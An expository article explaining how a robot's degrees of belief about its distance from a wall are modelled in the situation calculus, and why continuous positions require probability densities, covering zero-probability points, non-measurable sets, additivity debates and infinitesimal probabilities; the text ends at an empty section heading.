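# Belief about a robot's position when position is continuous: why single points get zero and how densities take their place

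## The robot, the wall and belief as a sum of weights

A robot rarely knows exactly where it is, because its sensors make errors and its wheels slip. Its programmers have to decide how it should represent an uncertain position. One common answer in artificial intelligence is to give the robot degrees of belief, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that measure how strongly it believes a statement such as "the wall is less than 9 units away". If the robot's possible positions form a finite list, each position carries a weight, and belief in a statement is the total weight of the positions where the statement is true. But physical position varies continuously, and adding up weights this way doesn't work for a continuous quantity. Probability densities can replace the weights, and researchers in logic and robotics have studied how this changes formal models of how an agent senses, moves and revises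 its beliefs.

The usual example is a robot in front of a wall. In *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems*, Belle and Levesque (2018) describe a robot that can move towards or away from the wall, and they write h for its distance from the wall. The robot cannot observe h directly, but it has a sonar that points at the wall. A sonar reading of 5 should raise the robot's degree of belief that the wall is 5 units away, but does not guarantee it. The robot's movements are also inexact. If it tries to move 1 unit towards the wall, it may cover only 0.9 without detecting the shortfall. It should still believe more strongly than before that it is closer to the wall.

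### Knowing and believing to a degree

Logicians commonly represent ignorance with possible worlds. A possible world is a complete state of affairs, and an agent that lacks information considers several of them possible. Suppose that only the robot's distance h from the wall matters, and that the robot considers ten worlds possible, one for each whole number h from 2 to 11. The robot knows a statement if the statement is true in all ten, so it knows that h is greater than 1. It does not know whether h is less than 9, because this is true in the worlds where h is 8 or less and false in the worlds where h is 9, 10 or 11.

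The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* explains that this is the standard definition in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge. Logicians often add the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. Belle and Levesque do not require this. If the robot has wrongly ruled out the actual world, it can "know" something false, and they remark that "believes" may then be the better word.

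This notion of knowledge is too coarse for a robot with a noisy sensor. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors in the Situation Calculus*, by Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, gives an example in which a sensor whose error never exceeds 2 units returns a series of readings ranging from 2.8 to 3.1. The reading of 3.1 rules out any true value below 1.1, and the reading of 2.8 rules out any above 4.8, so the robot knows that the value lies between 1.1 and 4.8. A hundred further readings of 3 would not change this knowledge, because every value in the range would remain possible. Yet even from a noisy sensor, so many readings near 3 are good evidence that the true value is near 3. Degrees of belief can represent that evidence because they allow some possible worlds to count for more than others.

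### Situations, actions and fluents

The robot also acts, so the worlds it considers possible change over time. The situation calculus is a logical language for describing such change. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out its early form in the 1960s, and later work on robot belief mostly uses Raymond Reiter's version.

A *situation* is a possible history of the world, made up of a starting state followed by a sequence of actions. S₀ is the actual starting situation, before any action has occurred. We write do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. For example, do(sonar(5), do(move(1), S₀)), read from the inside out, is the history in which the robot first moves 1 unit towards the wall and then gets a sonar reading of 5. The robot chooses to use the sonar but cannot choose the reading. The number that comes back is part of the name of the action that takes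 place, in this case sonar(5).

A *fluent* is a property whose value can differ between situations. The distance to the wall, h, is a fluent, so it takes a situation as its argument. h(S₀) is the distance at the start, and h(do(move(1), S₀)) is the distance after a move of 1 unit.

Each fluent has a *successor state axiom*, which states how every action changes it. Belle and Levesque use this one for a robot that stops when it touches the wall:

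- h(do(a, s)) = max(0, h(s) − z), if a is the action move(z);
- h(do(a, s)) = h(s), if a is any other action.

With h at 3, move(1) takes the robot to 2, and move(4) takes it to 0, because it cannot pass through the wall. The second line is needed because almost every action leaves almost every property alone. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of an object that keeps its colour when somebody picks it up, opens a door or elects a new prime minister of Canada. Without a general device, whoever writes the theory would need a separate sentence for each non-effect. This is the frame problem, and the successor state axiom is Reiter's solution to it. The solution assumes that the axiom covers every action that can change h. If a passer-by can push the robot and the axiom leaves pushing out, the theory will give wrong distances.

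Situations can also serve as possible worlds, as the logician Robert Moore observed. The actual starting situation is S₀, but a robot that does not know its distance considers other starting situations possible, each with its own value of h. Every action extends all of these histories by one step. If the robot began with ten candidates and then moved 1 unit, it has ten longer histories to consider, and the axiom gives the new value of h in each.

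### Weights, likelihoods and Bel

Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque introduced the discrete model of belief in 1999 in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, which extended their earlier account of sensors to unreliable movement. Researchers still build on this model. For example, *A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2025) studies robot programs whose test conditions refer to the robot's beliefs. Belle and Levesque's slightly simplified version of the model needs only two new ingredients.

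The *weight* p(s′, s) measures how much the robot counts situation s′ as a candidate when it is actually in situation s. Weights are never negative and need not add up to 1. Before any action has occurred, only starting situations can have a positive weight.

The *likelihood* l(a, s) states how probable action a is in situation s. For a movement that always goes exactly as planned, the likelihood is simply 1. For a sensor, the likelihood describes the pattern of its errors. A typical sonar has Gaussian errors, which means that they follow the bell curve. If the errors have mean 0 and variance σ², the likelihood of reading z is

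l(sonar(z), s) = e^(−(z − h(s))² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²).

A reading of 5 is thus far more likely when h is 5 than when h is 25. The likelihood may also depend on other features of the situation. In Belle and Levesque's example, a sonar's error variance rises from 1 to 16 when the temperature falls below 0.

One rule connects the two ingredients. When an action occurs, the new weight of each candidate is its old weight times the likelihood of the action there:

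p(do(a, s′), do(a, s)) = p(s′, s) × l(a, s′).

If the action is impossible in s′, the new weight is 0. The rule has the form of a successor state axiom, with p as the fluent, so the theory describes a change of belief the same way it describes a change of distance. A candidate with weight 0 stays at 0 whatever the robot senses later, because the rule multiplies the old weight.

The degree of belief in a statement φ, in situation s, is then

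Bel(φ, s) = (total of p(s′, s) over the situations s′ where φ holds) / (total of p(s′, s) over all situations s′).

The denominator is the *normaliser*. Dividing by it makes belief in a statement and belief in its negation add up to 1, whatever the scale of the weights.

The ten candidates have h equal to 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 11, and each has a weight of .1. The statement "h is less than 9" holds in seven of them, from 2 to 8. Their weights add up to .7 and all ten add up to 1, so Bel(h < 9) = .7. Giving every candidate a weight of 1 would produce the same answer, 7/10. If the robot moves exactly 1 unit towards the wall, each candidate passes its weight unchanged to a successor in which h is 1 smaller. The candidates now run from 1 to 10, eight of them are below 9, and Bel(h < 9) rises to .8. This new value follows from the axiom for h and the rule for weights, so nobody has to write a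 separate rule for how movement changes belief in "h < 9".

### Two doubts about numerical belief

Belle and Levesque open their paper with a passage in which McCarthy and Hayes express misgivings about bringing probabilities into the situation calculus. McCarthy and Hayes accepted that the language would eventually have to express the probabilities of events, but they objected to attaching a probability to every statement.

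One of their reasons concerned statements with quantifiers, such as "every door in the corridor is shut". It is unclear how to choose a number for such a statement that matches how strongly people believe it. The discrete model avoids this choice because its user puts weights on situations instead. The statement is either true or false in each situation, so the definition of Bel determines its number. The definition does not settle whether that number matches how strongly anyone actually believes the statement.

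Their other reason was that people seldom have the information to assign numerical probabilities, so a formalism that required them would be "epistemologically inadequate". The logical setting helps here, because the axioms about p do not have to single out one set of weights. Belle and Levesque describe a theory in which h is uniform either over the two values 2 and 3 or over the ten values from 1 to 10, without specifying which. Belief that h is at most 3 is 1 in the first case and .3 in the second, so the theory implies only that the degree of belief is either 1 or .3. This accurately reflects what the robot's designer knows, but it is less useful to a robot that needs a single figure to compare two courses of action.

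### One noisy reading

Sensing changes the weights without changing the distance. Belle and Levesque illustrate this with a robot whose distance h from the wall is either 2 or 3, each with a weight of .5. Its sonar, which has Gaussian error with mean 0 and variance 1, reads 2.

If h is 2, the reading is exactly right, and its likelihood is the height of the bell curve at its centre, 1/√(2π), or about .399. If h is 3, the reading is off by 1 unit, and the likelihood falls to about .242. The rule multiplies each old weight by the matching likelihood.

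| Distance h | Old weight | Likelihood of reading 2 | New weight | Degree of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .5 | .399 | .199 | .62 |
| 3 | .5 | .242 | .121 | .38 |

The new weights add up to about .320. Dividing each weight by this total gives a belief of .62 that the wall is 2 units away and .38 that it is 3 units away. The reading shifts belief only moderately, which is reasonable because the sensor's typical error is as large as the gap between the two candidates. A second reading of 2 would raise the larger belief to about .73 and a third to about .82, a gradual gain in confidence that the definition of knowledge could not express.

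The robot's earlier beliefs still affect what it believes after a reading. Bacchus and colleagues work through an example in which the robot senses its position along a line and all values are whole numbers. It starts with a belief of 1/2 in position 10 and 1/8 in each of positions 8, 9, 11 and 12. Its sensor is right half the time, reads one unit too high a quarter of the time, and reads one unit too low the remaining quarter. If the sensor returns 11, the rule gives a belief of 4/7 in position 10, 2/7 in position 11 and 1/7 in position 12. Position 10 is still the most likely because the robot's initial belief in it was so strong. After a second reading of 11, positions 10 and 11 each have a belief of 4/9.

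Belief in positions 8 and 9 has dropped to 0. The 1999 model of Bacchus and colleagues keeps the weights separate from a record of which situations the robot considers possible, a distinction that becomes important when position is continuous. Suppose the robot also knows that the sensor can never be wrong by more than 2 units. Position 8 would require an error of 3 units, so the robot knows that it is not there. Position 9 would require an error of only 2 units, so the robot does not know that position 9 is false, even though it has zero belief in it. The simplified version of the model has no separate record of possibility, so in its discrete form a weight of 0 represents both zero belief and impossibility.

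### Unreliable wheels

Bacchus and colleagues describe a noisy move with two numbers instead of one. In advance(x, y), x is the distance the robot tries to move and y is the distance it actually moves. The robot chooses x but never observes y, so it cannot tell advance(3.0, 3.2) from advance(3.0, 2.8). The successor state axiom uses y, because the actual movement determines where the robot ends up. The likelihood axiom specifies how probable each y is for a given x.

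Each old candidate now has several successors, one for each distance the wheels may have covered, and each successor receives the old weight times the likelihood of that distance. Suppose the robot is certain that h is 5 and tries to move 1 unit towards the wall. Its wheels cover the intended distance with probability 1/2, and one unit too little or too much with probability 1/4 each. Afterwards the robot has a belief of 1/2 that h is 4, and 1/4 for each of 3 and 5, so moving has made it less certain of its position.

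Bacchus and colleagues give a worked example for wheels of this kind, in which belief in the robot's most likely position starts at about .62. After the robot tries to move forward 1 unit, the highest belief in any one position falls to .40, and after it tries to move back, it falls to .33. One sensor reading then raises it to .58, but a robot that keeps moving without sensing will eventually lose track of where it is.

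### When distance is a real number

All of these calculations require candidates that one can list and weights that one can add. But a robot's real distance from a wall need not be a whole number, and may be 2.5 units or the square root of 7. The Gaussian sonar does not strictly fit the model either, because the bell curve describes a continuous range of errors. Belle (2020), in *Logic, Probability and Action*, points out that defining belief as a sum over worlds cannot handle such distributions. Bacchus and colleagues instead use discrete approximations, in which numbers have only finite precision.

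Suppose that h can be any real number from 2 to 12, and that the robot has no reason to favour one part of this range over another of the same length. Belle and Levesque expect the belief that h is less than 9 to be .7, as before, and this seems right, since 7 of the 10 units in the range lie below 9. But there is now a separate starting situation for every real number in the range, and the definition of Bel requires a weight for each one and a total of all the weights.

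## Why belief in an exact position is zero

If the robot's belief is uniform between 2 and 12, its degree of belief that its position h is exactly 5 has to be 0, and the same is true for every other exact position. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) models a robot's position as a continuous quantity and explains that such a quantity takes any exact value with probability zero because a single point has zero width. The result is easy to prove, and the proofs also show when an exact position can have a positive probability.

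### Three proofs

Suppose the robot gives every exact position from 2 to 12 the same positive degree of belief, e. These positions exclude one another, so the degrees of belief add up, and n positions together get n times e. Once n is larger than 1/e, the total is more than 1, the highest a degree of belief can be. The weight of .1 that worked for ten candidates fails for eleven, because the total would be 1.1. If e is one in a million, a million and one positions exceed the limit, and the interval contains far more than that.

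This proof assumes that all positions get equal belief. Another argument takes one position at a time and compares it with the intervals around it. If h is exactly 5, then h also lies between 5 − d and 5 + d, however small d is, so belief in "h = 5" cannot be greater than belief in that interval. When belief is uniform over a total length of 10, belief in this interval, which is 2d long, is .2d. With d at .5 this is .1, and with d at one millionth it is .0000002. Belief in "h = 5" must therefore be 0, the only degree of belief that is no greater than .2d for every positive d. The argument also works for beliefs that are not uniform, such as a bell curve centred on 7, as long as belief in an interval around the point shrinks towards 0 as the interval does.

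A third proof makes no assumption about the shape of the robot's belief. At most two positions can each have a probability of 1/2 or more. In general, at most n positions can each have a probability of 1/n or more, because n + 1 of them would add up to more than 1. Every positive probability is at least 1/n for some n, so we can list all the positions with positive probability by starting with any that have 1/2 or more, then adding any others that have 1/3 or more, and so on. Mathematicians call a set *countable* if its members can be listed like this, even if the list never ends.

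No list can contain every position from 2 to 12, as Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century. Given any list of positions, we can build a new number that starts with 2 and a decimal point. Its first decimal digit is 4, unless the first position on the list has a 4 there, in which case it is 5. The second digit depends in the same way on the second decimal digit of the second position, and so on. The new number lies between 2 and 3, and it differs from every position on the list in at least one digit. So the interval is *uncountable*, and all but countably many of its positions must have probability 0. TsviBT (2016), in *Uncountable sample spaces are way too large*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that nobody can specify a uniform distribution on an interval by assigning a number to each point.

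### Positions that keep a positive probability

An exact position can have positive probability even when the range of positions is continuous. Such a point is called an *atom*, and the third proof allows countably many of them. If the robot knows that it is in its charging dock, exactly 2 units from the wall, its belief that h = 2 is 1. If it is only .3 sure that it is docked, and otherwise considers its position uniform between 2 and 12, its belief is a mixed distribution, in which h = 2 is an atom of .3 and every other exact position has probability 0. Its belief that h is less than 9 is then .3 plus seven tenths of the remaining .7, or .79. Actions can also create atoms, as Belle and Levesque note for a robot that moves until it hits the wall.

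A distribution can even have infinitely many atoms. The fractions between 2 and 12 are countable, so one can list them and give the first a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, for a total of 1. Every stretch of the interval, however short, then contains atoms. But positions missing from the list still get 0, including the square root of 7, which is not a fraction. No distribution can give a positive probability to uncountably many positions, and a uniform distribution over an interval has no atoms at all.

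### Why the zeros do not add up to zero

The robot is certain that h lies between 2 and 12, so this interval has probability 1, even though each exact position in it has probability 0. These probabilities would conflict only if the definition of probability allowed us to add up the zeros for all the positions in the interval.

The definition starts with a set of possible states, in this case the real numbers from 2 to 12. An *event* is a set of states that has a probability. For example, the statement "h is less than 9" corresponds to the event that contains every state from 2 up to, but not including, 9. A *probability measure* is a rule that assigns a number to each event and meets three conditions:

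- no event has a negative probability;
- the set of all states has probability 1;
- if the events on a finite or countable list do not overlap, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities.

The last condition is *countable additivity*. Suppose we cut the interval in half at 7, then cut the right-hand half at 9.5, and keep halving the rightmost piece forever. The pieces have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, the probability of the whole interval. Countable additivity also implies that the probability that h is a fraction is 0, because the fractions between 2 and 12 are countable and each has probability 0 under uniform belief. The robot's degree of belief that h is irrational is therefore 1.

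The same reasoning does not extend to the whole interval, because its points cannot be put in a list and the condition does not apply to them. Easwaran's *Why Countable Additivity?* defines the sum of an infinite collection of non-negative numbers as the smallest number that the sum of any finite part of the collection does not exceed. By this definition, uncountably many zeros add up to 0. The interval can still have probability 1, because no condition requires an event's probability to equal the sum of the probabilities of its uncountably many points. Similarly, the interval is 10 units long even though each of its points has length 0.

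Critics object that limiting additivity to countable collections is arbitrary. Bruno de Finetti, the best known of them, accepted additivity only for finite collections. He wanted to allow a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which every ticket has probability 0 although one must win. Countable additivity rules this out. Critics also argue that any argument for countable additivity would equally support *full additivity*, which covers uncountable collections too. Full additivity would rule out the uniform distribution on an interval, which few if any theorists are willing to give up.

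Easwaran replies that uniform belief does not commit the robot to bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose a bookmaker asks the robot to sell, for each position x, a ticket that pays 1 if h is exactly x. The robot's belief in each position is 0, so the fair price of each ticket is 0. If the robot sold all the tickets at this price, exactly one would pay and the robot would be certain to lose 1, which would suggest that uniform belief is irrational. But nobody has a reason to sell a ticket for nothing when it can only lose money. Easwaran follows Brian Skyrms in assuming that an agent accepts only bets that are strictly better than fair. The robot then collects a positive amount for each ticket. Uncountably many positive amounts add up to infinity, for the same reason that a distribution cannot have uncountably many atoms, so the robot no longer faces a certain loss.

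In de Finetti's lottery, the seller still faces a certain loss. The bookmaker can pay 1/3 for the first ticket, 1/9 for the second, 1/27 for the third and so on, so the seller collects 1/2 in total but must pay out 1. The argument thus supports countable additivity but not full additivity, although it will only persuade people who think that a certain loss is a sign of irrational beliefs.

Easwaran also makes an argument that doesn't involve betting, by comparing de Finetti's lottery with one in which the number n wins with probability 1/2ⁿ. Every ticket has a better chance in the second lottery, which is absurd if both lotteries have the same tickets and exactly one winner. This objection doesn't apply to the uniform distribution on an interval, because no distribution can give uncountably many positions a probability above 0.

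This dispute does not affect the three proofs, because they add only finitely many probabilities at a time. Even someone who sides with de Finetti has to accept that exact positions have probability 0 under uniform belief. The proofs do assume that probabilities are real numbers, and some philosophers have proposed infinitesimal ones instead.

### Sets of positions with no probability

It would be convenient if every set of positions were an event. For uniform belief this is impossible under the standard axioms of set theory. Giuseppe Vitali found the first example of a set without a length in 1905, and the course note *A non-measurable set in (0, 1]* (2004) gives a one-page version of the proof for an interval of length 1. On the robot's interval it works like this:

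1. Bend the interval into a circle so that 12 meets 2, and treat the two ends as one position. Sliding a set of positions around the circle does not change its length, so under uniform belief it should not change its probability either.
2. Group the positions into families. Two positions belong to the same family if the distance between them is a fraction. For example, 5 and 5.5 are in the same family, but the square root of 7 is in a different one.
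3. Choose one position from each family, and call the set of chosen positions H.
4. For each fraction r from 0 up to, but not including, 10, make a copy of H and slide it r units around the circle.

There are countably many copies, because there are countably many fractions. No two copies overlap, because a shared position would put two different members of H in the same family. Together the copies cover the circle, because every position is a fraction away from the chosen member of its family. If H had a probability, every copy would have the same probability, and by countable additivity these would have to add up to 1. But the total is 0 if H has probability 0, and infinite if H has positive probability. So H cannot have a probability.

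The proof gives no instructions for choosing the members of H. It relies on the *axiom of choice*, which states that a set of such choices exists even when no rule picks them out. Li (2025), in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?*, reviews what happens if one gives up one of the assumptions:

- **The axiom of choice.** Robert Solovay proved in 1970 that a weaker axiom is consistent with every set of real numbers having a well-defined length. The weaker axiom permits countable sequences of choices, and Solovay's proof assumes the existence of a certain very large infinite set.
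- **Countable additivity.** With finite additivity alone, every set of positions on a line can have a probability that sliding leaves unchanged. This solution fails on the surface of a sphere, where the Banach–Tarski theorem produces a contradiction even from finite additivity. The direction in which a drone points its camera is a position on a sphere, so this case is relevant to robots too.
- **Invariance under sliding.** If sliding a set may change its probability, it is consistent for every set of positions to have one, again given strong assumptions about large infinite sets.

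Probability theorists usually keep all three assumptions and instead restrict which sets count as events. The standard family of events contains every interval and every set formed from intervals by taking complements and countable unions. H is not in this family, so a robot with uniform belief has no degree of belief that its position is in H.

Some philosophers consider this a serious gap. Li discusses an objection by Isaacs and colleagues that such gaps can spread to ordinary statements. Suppose the robot is certain that a lamp will light up exactly when the robot's position is in H. It then cannot have a degree of belief that the lamp will light up. Li answers that the trouble comes from admitting the link between the lamp and H as an event, since this indirectly brings in a set like H. Li also argues that an agent may reasonably ignore such sets, because no measurement could reveal whether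 a position belongs to one. Real instruments have limited precision and report intervals, and even an infinitely precise one would not help, because nothing specifies which positions are in H. This seems right for the robot at the wall, which never has to consider anything like H to use its sonar and motors.

### How the definition of Bel breaks down

In the discrete model, Bel is one total of weights divided by another. Bacchus and colleagues define a total over infinitely many situations much as Easwaran does, as the limit of the totals of finite selections. One of their axioms requires the total of all initial weights to be finite and positive. No assignment of weights can satisfy this axiom and represent uniform belief between 2 and 12.

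If every starting situation has a weight of 0, the totals in the numerator and denominator of Bel(h < 9) are both 0, so Bel(h < 9) is undefined. Sensing cannot change this, because a weight of 0 stays at 0.

If every starting situation has a weight of .1, or any other fixed positive weight, both totals are infinite, and infinity divided by infinity has no value either. The totals also can't distinguish one statement from another, because the total is infinite for "h is less than 9", for "h is at least 9" and for "h is less than 2.001". Counting positions instead of adding weights doesn't help, because a stretch of 1 unit contains as many positions as a stretch of 10, in the sense that the positions can be paired off. Each position x between 2 and 12 pairs with the position 2 + (x − 2)/10, which lies between 2 and 3, and this uses every position in the shorter interval exactly once.

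A finite sample of positions does not avoid the problem. With a thousand evenly spaced positions of equal weight, about 700 lie below 9, so the belief that the robot is below 9 is about .7. If half of the sample came from between 2 and 3, that belief would be much higher. The sample gives the right result only when its spacing is even, and even spacing is defined by length, which the weights of individual situations do not include.

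Unequal weights can meet the axiom, but only if no more than countably many situations have positive weight. The robot would then have a belief of 1 that its position is on a particular list, so its belief would not be uniform. Bacchus and colleagues acknowledge the limitation in a footnote to their definition of Bel. They note that in a continuous distribution "the probability of each point is 0", so one has to integrate over a set instead of adding up its elements.

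The same limit applies to actions. Bacchus and colleagues require the likelihoods of all the actions an agent cannot tell apart to add up to 1. When the robot tries to move 1 unit and its wheels may cover any real distance, at most countably many of those distances can have a positive likelihood. This is why each number in their discrete approximation of the bell curve stands for a small range. For example, 3.1 stands for the range from 3.05 to 3.15, and its likelihood is the area under the curve over that range.

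### Probability zero and impossibility

The robot is always at some exact distance from the wall. Suppose that distance is the square root of 50, or about 7.07. Before the robot took any readings, its degree of belief in exactly that distance was 0, even though it was the true distance. The same would be true wherever the robot was. If a belief of 0 meant that something was impossible, the robot would have to regard every position as impossible while being certain that it was in one of them.

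A set of states with probability 0 is a *null set*. Under uniform belief between 2 and 12, the statements "h = 5" and "h = 13" both correspond to null sets. The robot has ruled out 13 but not 5, so the probability alone does not distinguish the two cases. The 1999 version of the discrete model could distinguish them because it kept a separate record of possible situations. Similarly, a degree of belief of 1 does not always amount to knowledge. The robot's degree of belief that h is not exactly 5 is 1, although for all it knows h is 5.

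A degree of belief of 0 is also different from no degree of belief. Li points out that an agent who assigns no degree of belief to a statement has not judged it false or impossible. The robot believes "h = 5" to degree 0, but it has no degree of belief in "h is in H".

People who say that a wall is 5 units away mean that it is about 5 units away, perhaps to within .05. The robot's initial belief that the wall is within .05 of 5 is .01. A sonar reading of 5 can raise this belief considerably, but the belief that h is exactly 5 remains 0 after any number of readings from a sonar with Gaussian errors. Belle and Levesque expect a reading of 5 to increase the robot's belief that the wall is 5 units away. For a continuous h, this expectation only makes sense if "5 units away" refers to a small interval around 5.

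## Attempts to keep positive belief in exact positions

The simplest way to keep positive belief in every position is to divide the range into small cells and treat each cell as one position. Bacchus and colleagues round sensor and wheel errors in this way, and they suggest precomputing a table of areas under the normal curve and adding it to the theory as a set of equations. If readings have one decimal place and the standard deviation of the error is 1 unit, an error of 0 has a probability of about .04 and an error of 3.1 has a probability of about .0003. All the entries in the table are positive and add up to 1, so the definition of Bel works as before.

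### Rounding to a grid

The robot at the wall can also have positive belief in every cell. If its belief is uniform between 2 and 12, each of the 100 cells of width .1 gets .01. Cells of width .01 get .001 each, and cells of width .001 get .0001 each. Changing the grid gives the robot no new information, yet its belief that "h is 5" falls by a factor of ten each time and approaches 0 as the cells get narrower. Its belief that h is less than 9 is .7 on all three grids.

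Small movements cause a different problem. Suppose the cells are .1 wide and the robot moves exactly .04 towards the wall. If the theory rounds each new position to the nearest cell, every candidate stays where it was. After 25 such moves the robot has travelled a whole unit, but its beliefs have not changed. The theory can instead pass 40% of each cell's weight to the next cell at each move. The centre of the belief then moves the correct distance, but the belief also spreads out, because the weights do not record where inside a cell the robot might be. After 25 moves, a robot that started out certain of its cell would have a belief with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a unit, even though its wheels made no errors.

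Smaller cells reduce this problem but require much more computation. A robot on the floor of a room has two position coordinates and a heading, the direction it faces. In a room 10 metres square, cells of 10 centimetres and 1 degree make 100 × 100 × 360 cells, or 3.6 million. Cells of 1 centimetre and a tenth of a degree make 1,000 × 1,000 × 3,600, or 3.6 billion. Noisy movement increases the difference in computation, because it can carry the robot from one cell into many others. If the errors cover the same physical range on both grids, each cell in the finer grid has a thousand times as many possible destinations. There are also a thousand times as many cells, so calculating the new weights directly takes a million times as many multiplications.

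A defender of rounding can argue that nobody needs exact positions, since sensors report a limited number of digits and even a program written for real numbers runs on the finite list of numbers a computer can store. This is a good reason to use grids in practice, but it does not determine the weights. Computers usually store real numbers in a binary floating-point format, which has as many numbers between 2 and 4 as between 4 and 8 or between 8 and 16. If every stored number from 2 to 12 had the same weight, the robot's belief that h is less than 9 would be .85. To get .7, the programmer has to make each number's weight proportional to the length of the gap it stands for.

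A grid is therefore an approximation to a continuous distribution, and its weights have to come from that distribution. Bacchus and colleagues rely on the continuous distribution when they discuss a robot whose beliefs and errors all follow normal curves. They use the standard result that the sum of two independent normal quantities is also normal, which is exact for the continuous curves but only approximate for the rounded ones.

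### Positive weight for countably many worlds

A more flexible approach allows uncountably many possible worlds but gives positive weight to only countably many of them. Belle, Lakemeyer and Levesque (2016) developed such a logic in *A First-Order Logic of Probability and Only Knowing in Unbounded Domains* to determine what an agent should believe if a given set of statements is all that it believes. A world in their logic makes every basic statement true or false, and since there are infinitely many basic statements, there are uncountably many worlds. They prove that if the total weight of all worlds is finite, only countably many worlds have a weight above 0, using the same idea as the third proof in the previous section.

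The logic works well when the uncertainty is about separate facts. Suppose an agent believes to degree 1 that at least one of two doors is open, believes to degree .3 that the first door is open, and believes nothing else. Then it believes to degree .7 that only the second door is open. The logic also allows infinitely many objects, and the agent need not have a definite degree of belief in statements that its information leaves open. The limit on total weight is essential because, if every world had a weight of at least 1, there would be no finite total to divide by, and the agent would not believe even a tautology to degree 1.

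This logic cannot represent uniform belief about a continuous position, because that belief gives no single position a positive weight. It also cannot represent the belief that an endless series of coin tosses is fair and independent. Each world specifies the result of every toss, so its share of the total weight can be at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and must therefore be 0.

A thousand evenly spaced positions, each with .001 of the total weight, give roughly the right belief for fairly long intervals. But an interval of length .005 around one of these positions gets a belief of at least .001, whereas uniform belief would give it .0005. Any countable list of positions gives too much belief to short enough intervals around some of its positions.

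### Adding only finitely many beliefs

Even under de Finetti's finite additivity, a uniform belief must give every point probability 0, because the proofs in the previous section add only finitely many probabilities. Finite additivity does allow every set of positions to have a probability that stays the same when the set slides around the circle. Vitali's set H must then have probability 0, because its copies are separate and equally probable, and if H had a positive probability, enough copies would add up to more than 1. Yet countably many of these copies, each with probability 0, together cover the entire circle. Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, point out that there is more than one way to extend length to sets that lack one, and that the proof that it can be extended to all sets relies on a principle related to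 the axiom of choice. Two robots could therefore agree about every interval but disagree about more complicated sets, and no measurement would favour either robot.

Dropping countable additivity can even increase the number of positions with zero belief. Suppose the robot is certain that its position is a fraction. With countable additivity, it must have positive belief in at least one fraction, because countably many zeros add up to 0 rather than 1. With only finite additivity, it can have zero belief in every fraction, as in de Finetti's lottery.

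An example from the mathematician Lester Dubins shows that this freedom also interferes with learning. A beacon sends the robot a whole number. The robot believes to degree 1/2 that the beacon sends each number n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and to degree 1/2 that it uses de Finetti's fair lottery, in which every number has probability 0. Whatever number arrives, its likelihood is positive on the first hypothesis and 0 on the second, so multiplying the old beliefs by these likelihoods makes the robot certain of the first. The robot can work out before the number arrives that it will become certain of the first hypothesis, yet it still believes each hypothesis to degree 1/2.

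### Infinitesimal degrees of belief

All of these approaches use real numbers for degrees of belief. Some philosophers prefer to use other numbers so that they can keep *regularity*, the principle that a rational agent has zero belief only in what it has ruled out. The robot has ruled out "h = 13" but not "h = 5", so regularity requires its belief in "h = 5" to be greater than 0. No positive real number is small enough, so in 1980 David Lewis and Brian Skyrms each proposed an *infinitesimal*, a positive number smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n.

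The real numbers contain no infinitesimals, but in the 1960s Abraham Robinson constructed a larger number system, the *hyperreals*, that contains infinitesimals and infinite numbers. Hyperreals follow the usual rules of addition, multiplication and division. Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg applied the hyperreals to probability in 1969.

A hyperreal belief can be pictured as an infinitely fine grid. Take N evenly spaced points from 2 to 12, where N is an infinite whole number, and give each point a weight of 1/N. If 5 and 6 are on the grid, belief in "h = 5" is 1/N and belief in "h is 5 or 6" is 2/N, while belief in "h = 13" is 0. Belief that h is less than 9 is the number of grid points below 9 divided by N, which differs from .7 by at most an infinitesimal. Belief is a sum of weights, as in the discrete model. However, this grid misses some real positions, such as the square root of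 7. Other grids include every real position, but Bottazzi and Katz note that they cannot also be evenly spaced.

It is less clear how to add up infinitely many hyperreal beliefs, because the usual definition of an infinite sum does not carry over. Hofweber (2014), in *Cardinality Arguments*, therefore requires only finite additivity, but hopes that further work will produce additivity for collections of any size. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, use a new definition of infinite sums to build a theory of this kind. It combines regularity with what they call perfect additivity, meaning that an event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its points, even if there are uncountably many.

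### Is regularity worth keeping?

The most natural argument for regularity is that a robot with zero belief in both "h = 5" and "h = 13" appears to treat them alike. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, replies that the probabilities are only part of a probability model. The model also includes a set of possible states, which contains 5 but not 13. Easwaran suggests that one statement can count as more likely than another if it has a higher probability, or if it is true in every state where the other is true and in at least one more. By this rule, "h = 5" is more likely than "h = 13" although both have probability 0.

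The rule leaves some comparisons unsettled, such as "h = 5" against "h is 6 or 7", because neither includes the other. One could also compare the two by asking how likely each would be if one of them were true. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, accepts that such proposals rank possible events above impossible ones, but presents a counterexample to all of them. How best to compare events with probability 0 is therefore still an open question.

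Lewis also argued that an agent with zero belief in a possible statement would stubbornly refuse to believe it whatever the evidence. If the robot's belief in "h = 5" is 0, evidence that had a positive probability cannot raise it. Easwaran points out that infinitesimals do not remove this problem. Suppose the sonar displays readings to one decimal place, so a reading of 5.0 has an ordinary positive probability. After such a reading, the belief in "h = 5" is at most the old belief divided by the probability of the reading. An infinitesimal divided by an ordinary positive number is still infinitesimal, so the reading cannot make the robot confident that h is exactly 5. Only evidence that was infinitely improbable could do that.

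Infinitesimals do not help with Dubins's beacon either. Even if every number in the fair lottery has an infinitesimal probability instead of 0, the robot's belief in the lottery drops to an infinitesimal whatever number arrives.

### Coin tosses and turning robots

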